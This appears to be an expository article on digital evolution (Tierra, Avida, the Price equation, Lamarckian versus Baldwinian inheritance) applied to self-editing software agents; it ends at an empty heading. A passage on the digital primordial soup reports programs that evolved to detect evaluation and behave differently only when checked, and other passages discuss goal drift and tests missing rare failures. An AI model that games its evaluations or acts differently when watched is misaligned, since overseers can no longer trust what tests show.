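# How directed self-modification changes evolution in populations of software agents

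## What evolves in a population of programs, and what "directed" means

Digital evolution is evolution in populations of computer programs. Programs copy themselves, some copies differ from the original, and the programs that leave more copies make up more of the population over time. Researchers have studied such populations since the early 1990s, mainly in Tierra and Avida, two simulated worlds in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. Random copying errors produce the differences in these worlds. In several newer systems, a language model writes the changes instead. In some of these, the program being changed is an agent, which is software that carries out tasks by itself, sometimes including editing its own code. A self-edit is a change that an agent proposes to its own code, prompt or memory and that its successors inherit.

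Living things do very little directed self-modification. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary said in its announcement of a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" that such systems could inherit traits their predecessors had acquired, and could improve by design without waiting for a useful mutation. Luc Steels, a co-author, called the potential speed of this evolution "deeply alarming". Testing that claim requires exact terms, because "evolution by design" covers several processes that can occur separately.

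*The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2017) lists three requirements for evolution: replication, heritable variation and differences in fitness. Replication, for a program, means copying a file or a block of memory. Heredity covers whatever is copied, whether that is the instructions of a small program or an agent's source code, prompt and stored notes. A conversation the agent did not save is not inherited. Variation comes from a variation operator, the procedure that turns a parent program into a changed offspring program. Fitness is the rate at which a program leaves copies or, where a test (the evaluator) determines which programs are copied, the program's score on that test. A program and its descendants form a lineage.

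### Code and behaviour

Offspring inherit code, but selection acts on behaviour. Biologists make the same distinction between genotype and phenotype, and in Avida researchers can measure how much the two can differ. Fortuna and colleagues studied programs of 100 instructions, each drawn from a set of 26, which allows about 3 × 10^141 different programs. They described a program's behaviour by which of nine logical operations, such as AND and OR, it can compute on numbers from its environment, which gives only 512 possible behaviours.

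Almost all of the programs do nothing useful. The team drew about 1.5 billion at random to find 1,000 that could copy themselves, and none of those 1,000 could compute any of the nine operations. They then evolved programs with each of the 512 behaviours and changed the instructions step by step while holding the behaviour fixed. For every behaviour, this produced pairs of programs that did the same thing but differed at all 100 positions. According to *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, another Avida study, the AND task takes at least nine instructions in the right order, and an instruction affects fitness only as part of such a group.

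Changes that are unbiased in code can therefore still favour some behaviours over others. When Avida miscopies an instruction, it picks the replacement from the instruction set with equal probabilities. Yet for 90% of the pairs of behaviours that Fortuna and colleagues compared, a single change led from the more complex behaviour to the simpler one more often than the reverse, because far fewer programs produce the complex one. "Random" describes how a change comes about and does not imply that all results are equally likely.

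The gap also limits what an evaluator can learn. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people who breed increasingly complex AI systems will have to judge them "phenotypically", by what they do, and that such testing can miss rare catastrophic failures. Two agents with identical test results may run on quite different code and behave differently in a situation that nobody tested.

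### Three sources of variation

Three questions separate the ways in which a changed program can arise.

| | What information shapes the change? | Who or what proposes it? | What do offspring inherit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | None about whether the change will help | The copying process, through a chance error | The altered code |
| Lamarckian inheritance | The parent's experience with its tasks | The parent, by learning while it runs | An improvement that the parent already uses |
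| Model-guided variation | The parent's code, often its scores and error messages, and whatever the language model absorbed in training | A language model | A rewritten program that has not yet run |

Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, offer three criteria for distinguishing Lamarckian change from random change. In a Lamarckian process, the environment causes a heritable change, the change falls on specific genes, and it helps the organism cope with whatever caused it. In a Darwinian process, changes arise at random and the environment only favours some of them. Koonin and Wolf's clearest biological case is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that cuts a fragment from an invading virus and stores it in the cell's own DNA. The cell uses the fragment to recognise that virus later, and daughter cells inherit the resistance.

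Such cases are rare in biology because an organism has no general way of writing a learned skill back into its genome. Software agents can pass on what they learn. An agent that fails at some kind of task, works out a better procedure, saves it to a file and hands the file to its copies meets all three criteria. Koonin and Wolf stress that Lamarck meant useful traits, not just any acquired ones, so the change must be an improvement. If a crash corrupts a memory file and the agent's descendants go on copying it, the corruption is acquired and inherited but not Lamarckian.

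Model-guided variation differs from Lamarckian inheritance mostly in when a change is tested. A Lamarckian parent has tried the improvement in its own work before passing it on, whereas a language model that reads a parent program and writes a new version produces an untested change, which gets its first real trial when the offspring runs. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that use language models to improve programs, work this way. So does the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code. If an agent uses a language model to turn the day's failures into a new prompt, tests the prompt on further tasks and then copies itself, the self-edit could reasonably be called both Lamarckian and model-guided.

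Lamarckian and model-guided variation are both directed, meaning that their changes are more likely than chance to move towards some target, which need not be fitness. *Culture without copying or selection*, a paper on how human traditions change, describes alterations that favour certain forms without favouring better-adapted ones. For example, people who retell Cinderella from memory may keep restoring the pumpkin coach because it is memorable, whether or not this makes the story more successful. A language model could likewise keep rewriting programs into the style most common in its training data, regardless of whether that style helps.

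Authors use these terms differently, which can mislead readers. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare Darwinian, Lamarckian and "agent-directed" evolution in a mathematical model of population growth. Their Darwinian case has no mutation, so selection acts on a fixed set of behaviours. Their agent-directed case adds a search among several variants to Lamarckian learning, and it does not require a language model.

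### Proposing and selecting

A directed proposal must still go through selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents proposal and selection separately. A table of probabilities gives the chance that parent program m suggests program n as its successor, and a fitness function gives the amount of computing resource that people allot to each program's descendants. Harris treats the probabilities as outside human control once a program is running, but people decide, at least for now, whether to run what it suggests.

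Proposing changes and judging them can push a population in different directions. Random proposals can produce steady improvement if the evaluator is strict, which is Darwin's original idea, while even highly directed proposals produce no change if the evaluator rejects them all. Lo and Zhao's agent falls between these cases. It generates several variants of itself each generation, and an external evaluator keeps the one closest to a target that the agent need not know. So a population's movement in some direction does not by itself show whether the proposals or the judging caused it.

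### The Price equation

The usual tool for dividing up such a change is an equation that George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, published in 1970. Let z be any measurable trait and w the fitness of a program, and let Δz be the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Then

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × Δz) / mean w

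Cov is the covariance across parents, which is positive when programs with more of the trait also leave more copies. E is the average across parents. The covariance part, called the selection term, measures how the mean changes because some types become more common. The rest, called the transmission term, measures how the mean changes because offspring differ from their parents, giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

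Take a population with two equally common types of agent, and let z be the share of tasks on which an agent takes a certain shortcut. One type has z = 0.2 and fitness 1, and the other has z = 0.6 and fitness 3. The variation operator edits every offspring so that its z is 0.05 higher than its parent's.

The mean trait starts at 0.4 and mean fitness is 2. The average of w × z is (1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6) / 2 = 1.0. Subtracting 2 × 0.4 leaves a covariance of 0.2, and dividing by mean fitness gives a selection term of 0.10. Since Δz is 0.05 for every program, the transmission term is 0.05. The mean should therefore rise to 0.55. Counting the offspring directly gives the same mean, since a quarter have z = 0.25 and three quarters have z = 0.65.

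If every agent has z = 0.6 and fitness 3, the covariance is zero and selection contributes nothing, but editing still adds 0.05. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) traces back to Price another way of writing the selection term, as the slope of relative fitness against the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. Without variance, this product is zero however steep the slope. In the earlier example, the slope is 2.5 and the variance is 0.04, which again gives 0.10.

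Selection also tends to reduce the variance it depends on. If the two lineages keep their fitnesses of 1 and 3, the fitter one makes up three quarters of the population after one generation and nine tenths after two. The selection term falls from 0.10 to 0.06, then to about 0.026 and 0.009. Editing adds 0.05 each generation, so its contribution starts at half the size of selection's but is larger from the third generation on.

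*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) draws the same contrast for human culture. When people adjust a custom by trial and error and pass on the adjusted version, the change doesn't depend on how much variation the population has, whereas selection among existing customs does. A constant step of 0.05 is a simplification, because the share of tasks on which an agent takes a shortcut can't exceed 100%, and an operator that aims at a target will usually take smaller steps as it gets close.

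Gardner presents the equation as an identity that defines selection and transmission, not as a forecast. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), which prints it in the form used here, classes it as an accounting correspondence. The equation is still useful because it is general. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies the same division to the algorithms that train neural networks, so learning within a program and selection between programs can be described together.

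The division depends on what counts as an offspring, which is easy to get wrong with directed variation. Suppose every parent has z = 0.4 and writes two candidates, one at 0.45 and one at 0.35, and the evaluator discards the lower one before it runs. The surviving offspring exceed their parents by 0.05. Because the parents are all alike, the whole change is counted in the transmission term, even though the operator had no preferred direction and the evaluator caused the change. To separate the operator's effect from the evaluator's, an experimenter has to keep the rejected candidates in the record or carry out a neutral run, in which programs copy and vary without selection. Operator bias is the average direction in which the operator moves a trait under those conditions.

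### Two meanings of drift

The selection term can include the effects of chance. Suppose the two types had fitnesses of 1 and 3 only because one happened to get more processor time that day. The selection term would still be 0.10. Gardner removes these effects by defining w as the number of copies a program would leave on average over all the outcomes that might have occurred.

Genetic drift is the change in the shares of different types that is due to luck. Koonin and Wolf treat it as a third mode of evolution, alongside the Darwinian and Lamarckian modes, and call it "Wrightian" after the geneticist Sewall Wright. Unlike the other two, it does not produce adaptation. It has no preferred direction, and it matters more in a population of twenty than in one of twenty thousand.

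Goal drift is change over generations in what a population's agents pursue, measured by their behaviour and compared with what their designers intended. Unlike genetic drift, it need not come from chance, since selection or a biased operator may also cause it. If the designers of the shortcut-taking agents wanted them to take the shortcut on a fifth of tasks, then the rise from 0.40 to 0.55 is goal drift, even though chance played no part in it. Lo and Zhao warn of objectives that diverge from human intentions, and in their model the cause is an evaluator with the wrong target, towards which the agents move quite reliably.

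### Speed, diversity and predictability

Whether directed variation speeds up adaptation depends partly on the transmission term for fitness. Harris substitutes fitness for the trait, which makes the selection term equal to the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. This is never negative. In the example it is 0.5, enough to raise mean fitness from 2 to 2.5. Random mutation mostly reduces this gain. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* explains that in Avida some mutations are neutral and most of the others are harmful or lethal. Directed edits could add to the gain instead, but this isn't guaranteed. Harris describes a chain of programs, each designing a single successor, in which fitness falls towards zero.

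Diversity also affects how fast a population adapts. Edits that push every program towards the same form remove the variance that selection depends on, so a population might adapt quickly for a while and then have little left to select from. An operator that proposed many different improvements would have the opposite effect.

The last question is whether goal drift becomes easier to predict. A steady operator bias, measured in a neutral run, should give some indication of where a population is heading, whereas chance alone would give none. But when agents write the edits, each generation of edits also changes the editor, so a bias measured in the first generation may no longer hold in the tenth.

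## Random mutation in Tierra and Avida

Tierra and Avida show how far populations of programs can evolve when their mutations are random. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra around 1990, and Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown followed with Avida in 1993. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) reports that an earlier attempt to add mutation to Core War, a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory, produced too many unstable programs for proper experiments. Ray avoided this problem by designing a machine language that tolerates small changes and by preventing programs from overwriting one another.

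### Copying, errors and death in Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer whose machine language has 32 instructions. Its memory, which Ray calls the "soup", holds about 60,000 instructions. Each run starts with a single program of 80 instructions that can only copy itself.

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes how the program copies itself. The program begins with one label of four blank instructions and ends with another. It first finds its length by subtracting the address of one label from that of the other. It then reserves a block of free memory of that length and calls its copying procedure, a loop that copies one instruction at a time into the new block. When the loop ends, the program executes a "divide" instruction. The copy then gets its own simulated processor and begins the same cycle, while the parent reserves another block and copies itself again.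 The original program takes 839 steps to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one.

Tierra introduces random errors in three ways. It flips one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the original program contain such an error. It also flips bits anywhere in the soup at a lower rate, including in running programs. Finally, it executes some instructions slightly wrongly, so an instruction to add one occasionally adds two or nothing.

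Programs in Tierra take turns on the processor in short time slices. The experimenter sets how slice size depends on program length. Equal slices favour short programs, which need fewer steps per copy, and slices proportional to length remove that advantage. Once memory is 80% full, with about 375 programs of the original length, a routine that Ray named the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when it executes an instruction that fails. Old and faulty programs therefore tend to be deleted first. Tierra has no evaluator to score the programs.

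### Shrinking genomes and parasites

When Ray set Tierra to favour small programs, they shrank quickly. The shortest one he describes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps to copy itself, which made it 5.75 times as efficient as the original. In other runs with the same settings but different random numbers, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, however long the runs continued. Ray interprets these endpoints as local optima, from which the population could not easily reach better programs by small changes.

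Programs shrank because of the way Tierra allotted processor time. When each program's time slice was proportional to its length, populations stayed near 80 instructions long for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to lengths of 400 to 800 within another million or two.

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. In the original program, the label of the copying procedure differs by one bit from the label that marks the program's end. If that bit flips, the program identifies the start of the copying procedure as its own end, measures its length as 45 instructions, and copies only those. The offspring has no copying procedure, so it cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra protects a program's memory only against writing, and any program may run another's code. When the short program calls for a copying procedure, Tierra searches the surrounding few hundred instructions,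 and if it finds a neighbour's procedure, the parasite uses that to copy itself.

Because the parasites are short, they multiply faster than their hosts until hosts become scarce. The parasites' calls then fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. Ray had not designed parasitism, or the adaptations that followed, into the first program. In his runs, 79-instruction programs evolved that resisted the parasites, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that got past the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" evolved later. They captured the processor of any parasite that called their code, used it to copy themselves, and drove the parasites extinct.

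### Rewards in Avida

Avida uses self-copying programs, as Tierra does, but adds an evaluator. In O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003), Adami says the most important difference from Tierra is that Avida can reward programs for useful computations.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used a typical Avida set-up, a grid of 3,600 cells with one program in each. The starting program has 50 instructions, of which 15 do the copying and 35 are filler. It copies itself one instruction at a time, and each copied instruction has a 0.25% chance of being replaced with a random one. Each offspring also has a 5% chance of losing an instruction and a 5% chance of gaining one. The starting program's offspring therefore have 0.225 mutations on average, and about four in five are exact copies.

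When a program divides, Avida places the offspring randomly in the parent's cell or one of the eight around it, deleting any program already there. Whether a program dies therefore depends on where births happen and on chance, not on its age or faults.

In Avida, a program's processor time is proportional to its length multiplied by its rewards. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* points out that the length factor removes any built-in pressure to shrink. A program earns rewards by performing any of nine logical operations on 32-bit numbers. The simplest operations double its speed, and the hardest, EQU ("equals"), multiplies it by 32. EQU compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. All 32 bits have to be right, and Avida rewards each operation only once in a program's life. The rewards multiply,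 so a program that performs all nine runs about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performs none.

EQU is hard because Avida's language has only one logical instruction, nand. A program has to execute nand at least five times and move the intermediate results to the right places. The shortest version that Lenski and his co-authors could write by hand took 19 instructions.

### The EQU experiments

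Darwin argued that complex organs evolve through simpler stages that are useful in themselves, often for a different purpose. Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami tested this by changing which of the simpler operations Avida rewarded. Each population ran for nearly 16,000 generations, based on how fast the starting program copied itself.

| Operations that Avida rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
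|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines results from 36 sets of rewards, each tested in ten populations. EQU evolved at least once under every set, so no single simpler operation or pair of them was essential. Chance could explain the gap between 46% and 34%, but it is very unlikely to explain the zero. The populations rewarded only for EQU also tried more programs, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, so a shortage of attempts does not explain the zero either.

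Lenski and colleagues then looked at how the first EQU programs worked. In one population they traced in detail, the program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 destroyed EQU. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler operations. A single mutation completed EQU in this population, as in 19 of the 23 populations that evolved it, but the lineage had already assembled nearly all the other parts. The last step usually damaged something else, and in 20 of the 23 populations it would have lowered fitness if Avida had not rewarded EQU.

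One could object that the experimenters biased the result by rewarding the simpler operations. Lenski and his co-authors reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. This answers the objection as far as Darwin's argument is concerned, but it also means that anyone who wants random mutation to produce a complex function needs an environment that rewards some of the steps towards it.

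### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

In the traced population, the lineage that led to EQU took 111 mutational steps, including the one that produced EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these two came immediately before EQU and destroyed the ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest operations. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype, yet the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation in the EQU program, it could no longer perform EQU. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the step immediately before it was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that step.

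Tracing a winning lineage backwards cannot show what would have happened without the harmful step, because the population might have found another way. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013), Covert, Lenski and colleagues tested this directly by blocking harmful mutations in some Avida populations but not in others. Lenski had described such an experiment to O'Neill ten years earlier, in which the software tests each mutation before it happens and then allows or blocks it. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness despite the immediate harm, because some harmful mutations combined with later ones to produce improvements that the populations could not otherwise reach.

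Arthur Covert, the first author, wrote on his blog that these lucky combinations are extremely rare, that evolution can stall for very long periods without them, and that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will turn out to matter. The effect also appears outside Avida. In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) simulated evolving RNA molecules and found that initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as initially helpful ones, partly because the harmful ones became helpful while they were spreading. An evaluator that rejects every change that lowers the score would discard such mutations before they could become helpful, whether they came from copying errors or from a language model.

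### How many mutations help

Most mutations in Avida are neutral or harmful, and Lenski and his co-authors say only that a small fraction raise fitness. The proportions vary between programs because they depend on how much of the program is in use. In their starting program, 15 of the 50 instructions are necessary for copying, so about 30% of mutations that replace an instruction hit an essential one. Most of these are probably lethal. The other 70% hit filler, and most of those probably have no effect. No single replacement can produce even the simplest logical operation, which takes several mutations.

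The first EQU program in the traced population was more fragile. Disabling any one of 35 of its 60 instructions destroyed EQU, and with it a 32-fold reward, so at least half of random replacements would probably have been harmful. In their survey of Avida programs, Fortuna and colleagues likewise found that the more complex a program's behaviour, the larger the share of single changes that leave it unable to copy itself. They also tried every possible replacement of one instruction in the 1,000 self-copying programs they had found by random sampling. The resulting 2.5 million variants showed only 13 of the 512 possible behaviours.

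The 45 helpful steps on the way to EQU are a poor guide to how often mutations help, because they come from the surviving lineage. Most harmful mutations disappeared along with the programs that carried them.

### Survival of the flattest

Harmful mutations also affect which programs win. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which similar programs lie close together and fitter ones stand higher. A program on a steep peak may copy itself quickly while most of its mutants do badly. A program on a lower, flatter hill copies itself more slowly, but its mutants do almost as well as it does.

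In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues, including Lenski and Adami, published *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, which compared Avida programs that had evolved at different mutation rates. From each of 40 programs they evolved two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common program from the high-mutation population. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at various mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster program won at lower rates and the slower one won at higher rates.

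At high mutation rates, a program that copies itself quickly can lose to a slower one if more of its mutations are lethal. Suppose program A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as program B, but 80% of A's mutations are lethal and only 40% of B's. With U mutations per copy on average, the share of offspring without a lethal mutation is e^(−0.8U) for A and e^(−0.4U) for B. At U = 0.5, A produces viable offspring at 1.5 × 0.67, or about 1.0, times B's copying rate, compared with 0.82 for B. At U = 2, the figures are 0.30 for A and 0.45 for B, so B spreads faster. The two rates are equal when U is close to 1.

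At high mutation rates, selection favours programs that still work after a mutation, even over programs that copy themselves faster. Tests of the unmutated program do not measure this robustness, so predicting the winner from copying speed alone would have given the wrong answer.

### Evolved mutation rates

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter fixed the mutation rate. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) let it evolve in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*. To find the best rate, they first ran Avida populations for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per copy, with 50 runs at each. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per copy of a 100-instruction program, a rate at which fewer than one offspring in 100 is an exact copy.

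In the next experiment, each offspring had a 50% chance of having a slightly different mutation rate from its parent. Some populations started at a rate of 10 and others at 0.001. Both groups ended far below the best fixed rate of 4.6, although those that started at 10 passed through it on the way down. Fitness relative to the starting program, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was about 10^14.5 in the populations with the best fixed rate, 10^4.6 in those that started high and 10^1.2 in those that started low.

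Low mutation rates won because they led to fewer damaged offspring in the next generation, while the benefits of mutation may take hundreds of generations to appear. In contests between programs that differed only in their mutation rate, those that never mutated eliminated those with a rate of 4.6 in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations.

Clune and colleagues suspected that the shape of the fitness landscape was responsible, so they built simplified ones. Where the valleys between peaks were narrow or absent, populations evolved mutation rates close to the best. Where the valleys were wide, the rates fell far below it. The decline also reinforces itself, because a population that mutates less takes longer to cross a valley, which prolongs the advantage of not mutating. They conclude that on complex problems a high fixed rate will often do better than one that evolves. Agents that control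 how often they edit themselves could face the same conflict, if a bad edit immediately reduces the number of copies they make and a good one takes generations to increase it.

### The digital primordial soup

Tierra and Avida both start from a hand-written program that can already copy itself. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) starts from random bytes. Its 524,288 programs are each 32 bytes of machine code for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. The system has no copying command. It joins two programs into one 64-byte memory, runs the result from the first byte for up to 512 instructions, and then cuts it in half again. If one program's code writes that program's bytes over the other, two copies come out. Tierra's memory protection prevents this kind of overwriting.

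The programs are on 32 separate grids, each with its own polynomial to compute. A program that gives the right answer for three test inputs has up to a 100% chance of starting an interaction in that round, compared with 30% for a program that fails. Passing gives a program more opportunities to copy itself, but the program must still do the copying. Mutation also changes a random byte in one of every 64 programs each round.

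Copying emerged reliably within a million rounds. The first successful copiers were long chains of repetitive instructions that filled all 32 bytes and left no room for anything else, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Programs that used the Z80's block-copy instruction later replaced them. These needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose again. The compact copiers were also more likely to keep working after a mutation, so they took over even when the researchers switched the tasks off, though more slowly. When the researchers removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, populations with tasks evolved a copying loop from another instruction.

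Variation comes from running code that changes programs as well as from random bytes. Ray had already noticed something similar in Tierra, where parasites moved pieces of code between programs and evolution could continue without bit flips. Such rearrangements still count as random mutation here, because nothing biases them toward helpful changes.

Cicala and colleagues also found that evolution needed stepping stones, as in the EQU experiments. When the whole population worked on one task at a time, it solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, and giving partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help. It did much better when the tasks had separate grids and 5% of interactions were with a partner drawn from the whole population, which allowed solutions to easy tasks to spread to the grids for harder ones.

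In some runs, the system penalized programs for slow computation, but only while checking their answers. As a result, a minority of programs evolved to stop early during the check but not during interactions. They detected the check by reading a register that was almost always non-zero during it and always zero otherwise. Some Avida organisms have exploited a researcher's test in a similar way.

### A baseline for speed, diversity and repeatability

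Random mutation takes many trials. In principle, 16 mutations could have turned the starting program of the 2003 experiments into one that performs EQU. The successful lineages took between 51 and 721 mutational steps, and the average population in that environment tried about 12 million different programs over a run. Directed variation could therefore save many trials, although a trial that needs a language model takes far more computation than a copying error. A fair comparison would also need a well-chosen mutation rate, because the rate mattered so much in the experiments by Clune and his co-authors. In Tierra, genomes shrank fastest when mutation affected one program in four per generation, and at two or four times that rate the population often died out.

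Diversity depends heavily on how the programs interact. One Tierra run of 2.56 billion instructions produced programs of 1,180 different lengths, 367 of which reached a population of five or more. In a test without mutation, Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths together, and only the eight shortest survived. When he repeated the test with a parasite, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's. Avida's early populations could vary less, since every program had the same environment and, as Adami told O'Neill, only one species lived in it. Populations differed far more between runs. The first programs to perform EQU in the 23 successful populations were 49 to 356 instructions long and used 17 to 43 instructions for EQU.

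How repeatable evolution looks depends on whether one compares functions or code. Fortuna and colleagues evolved 1,000 populations with rewards for different operations. Of the 512 possible combinations of operations, 12% appeared in more than 90% of the populations, while 60% appeared in only 10%. Populations can also reach the same task by different routes. In the digital primordial soup, populations that had to evolve their own copying reached a given task from a wider range of earlier tasks than populations with built-in, exact copying did. The populations with built-in copying solved more of the hard tasks, so more varied routes did not lead to better results.

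EQU evolved in 23 of 50 runs, which gives a rough estimate of how often it evolves under random mutation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 60%. In an experiment of the same size, a directed operator would have to produce EQU in about 34 of 50 runs before the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

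## Lamarckian inheritance: passing on what was learned

Programs in Tierra and Avida do not learn while they run. In programs that do, Lamarckian inheritance works as a loop of four steps:

1. A program inherits code or settings from its parent.
2. It learns by trying changes and keeping the ones that work.
3. It writes what it has learned into the part of itself that copying passes on.
4. It copies itself, and the copies begin at step 1 with the learned version.

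The third step, write-back, makes the loop Lamarckian. Without it, learning can still affect evolution through the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. Individuals that can learn a useful skill leave more offspring, so the genes that make the skill learnable spread. Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* gives the example of short-necked animals that stretch to reach leaves and pass on their ability to stretch rather than a stretched neck.

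| | What the evaluator scores | What offspring inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The program as it was born | The code it was born with |
| Baldwinian | The program after learning | The code it was born with |
| Lamarckian | The program after learning | The learned version |

In all three cases, random mutation may also change what offspring inherit. In the Price equation, learning without write-back acts through the selection term because it changes fitness. Write-back also contributes to the transmission term, because offspring then inherit something different from what their parents inherited.

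Turney points out that the Baldwin effect has a second half. Learning takes time and energy and sometimes fails, so in a stable environment selection may gradually replace a learned skill with an inborn one. The result looks Lamarckian, although nothing an individual learned entered its genes.

### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built a deliberately extreme test of the Baldwin effect. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene of type 1 makes the connection, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? puts in a switch that the organism can set by learning. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible networks is useful. All the others are equally bad, so without learning, an organism whose network is nearly correct has no advantage over the rest.

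*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes a population of 1,000 organisms in which each gene starts with a 50% chance of being ? and a 25% chance each of being 1 or 0. An organism has 1,000 trials in its life. In each trial it sets all its switches at random, and if it finds the useful network, it stops and keeps those settings. The earlier it succeeds, the more likely it is to become a parent. Its offspring inherit its genes but not its switch settings.

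An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed. At the start, about three in 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes (0.75^20 is about 0.003), and these typically have 13 switches to set. The chance of finding the right combination of 13 switches in 1,000 random trials is about 11%. With ten switches it is 62%, and with five an organism needs only 32 trials on average. Each extra correct gene halves the number of combinations to search, so selection can favor organisms with more correct genes, where before it could favor only those with the complete set.

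With learning, the wrong genes disappeared in about 20 generations. Without learning, evolution never solved the problem. Part of the difficulty was keeping a solution, because mating mixes the genes of two parents. Hinton and Nowlan calculated that a successful organism would have, on average, fewer than one successful offspring without learning and more than one with it.

The switches did not disappear, and according to Houghton, the population settled at about 55% correct genes and 45% switches. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little selection pressure to fix the last few connections, since a few trials are enough to set a few switches. But 45% of 20 genes is nine switches, which take 512 random trials on average, so this can't be the whole explanation. Harvey (1993), in *The puzzle of the persistent question marks*, treats the leftover switches as a case of genetic drift.

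The size of the saving depends on whether one counts organisms or trials. Twenty generations produce 20,000 organisms, far fewer than a million, but those organisms may run up to 20 million trials. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a trial takes far fewer resources than producing a new organism. That is reasonable for animals, but for software agents a trial often takes more, because copying a file uses almost no resources and running an agent on a task uses a lot.

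### How write-back can trap a population

Learning can help evolution less when offspring inherit the results than when they do not. Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994), in *Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization*, modelled a simple evolutionary algorithm and found problems on which Lamarckian search settled on the same inferior solution as search without learning, while Baldwinian search found the best one. Both used the same learning procedure, so write-back accounted for the difference.

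Their mathematical model was very simple, with strings of four bits, an infinite population and a single step of learning, according to *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026). Later comparisons have still mostly agreed with it, finding that Lamarckian search tends to be faster on easy problems and more likely to get stuck on hard ones.

Benito and colleagues explain the trap with a puzzle in which a string of bits scores points for each block of ones it completes, counting from the left. Within the first incomplete block, zeros score better than ones. With blocks of four, 1111 scores highest, followed by 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111. Learning makes the best available one-bit change at each step, so it turns 0011 into 0000 but 0111 into 1111.

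Suppose a program is stuck at 0000 and its offspring mutates to 0011. In the Lamarckian version, the offspring learns its way back to 0000 and writes that into its code, erasing the two new 1s. The lineage can escape only if a single round of mutation changes three bits. The Baldwinian offspring also learns its way back to 0000, and so scores as well as its parent, but its code stays 0011. One more mutation can change the code to 0111, and learning can then reach 1111.

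Benito and colleagues proved how the expected number of generations grows with string length, n, when one parent produces one offspring at a time. For blocks of k bits, it grows as n^(k+1) without learning, as n^k with Lamarckian inheritance and as n^2 with Baldwinian learning. Learning also requires evaluations. If each step of learning takes n evaluations, Lamarckian inheritance loses its advantage over no learning. Baldwinian learning is then slower than both for blocks of two bits, equally fast for blocks of three and faster for blocks of four or more.

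They also ran experiments on networks. The first task was to find the largest set of points with no two linked. On one collection of large random networks, the average set had 42.1 points with Baldwinian learning, 37.8 with Lamarckian inheritance and 30.7 without learning. Learning here was a limited repair that removed points until no links remained and never added any. The second task was to divide a network in two so as to cut as many links as possible. For this task the learning procedure was more thorough, and the Baldwinian and Lamarckian versions performed almost equally well. Each version had 40,000 evaluations, not counting the work done during learning, and the Baldwinian version took the most computing time.

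### Robots that inherit learned controllers

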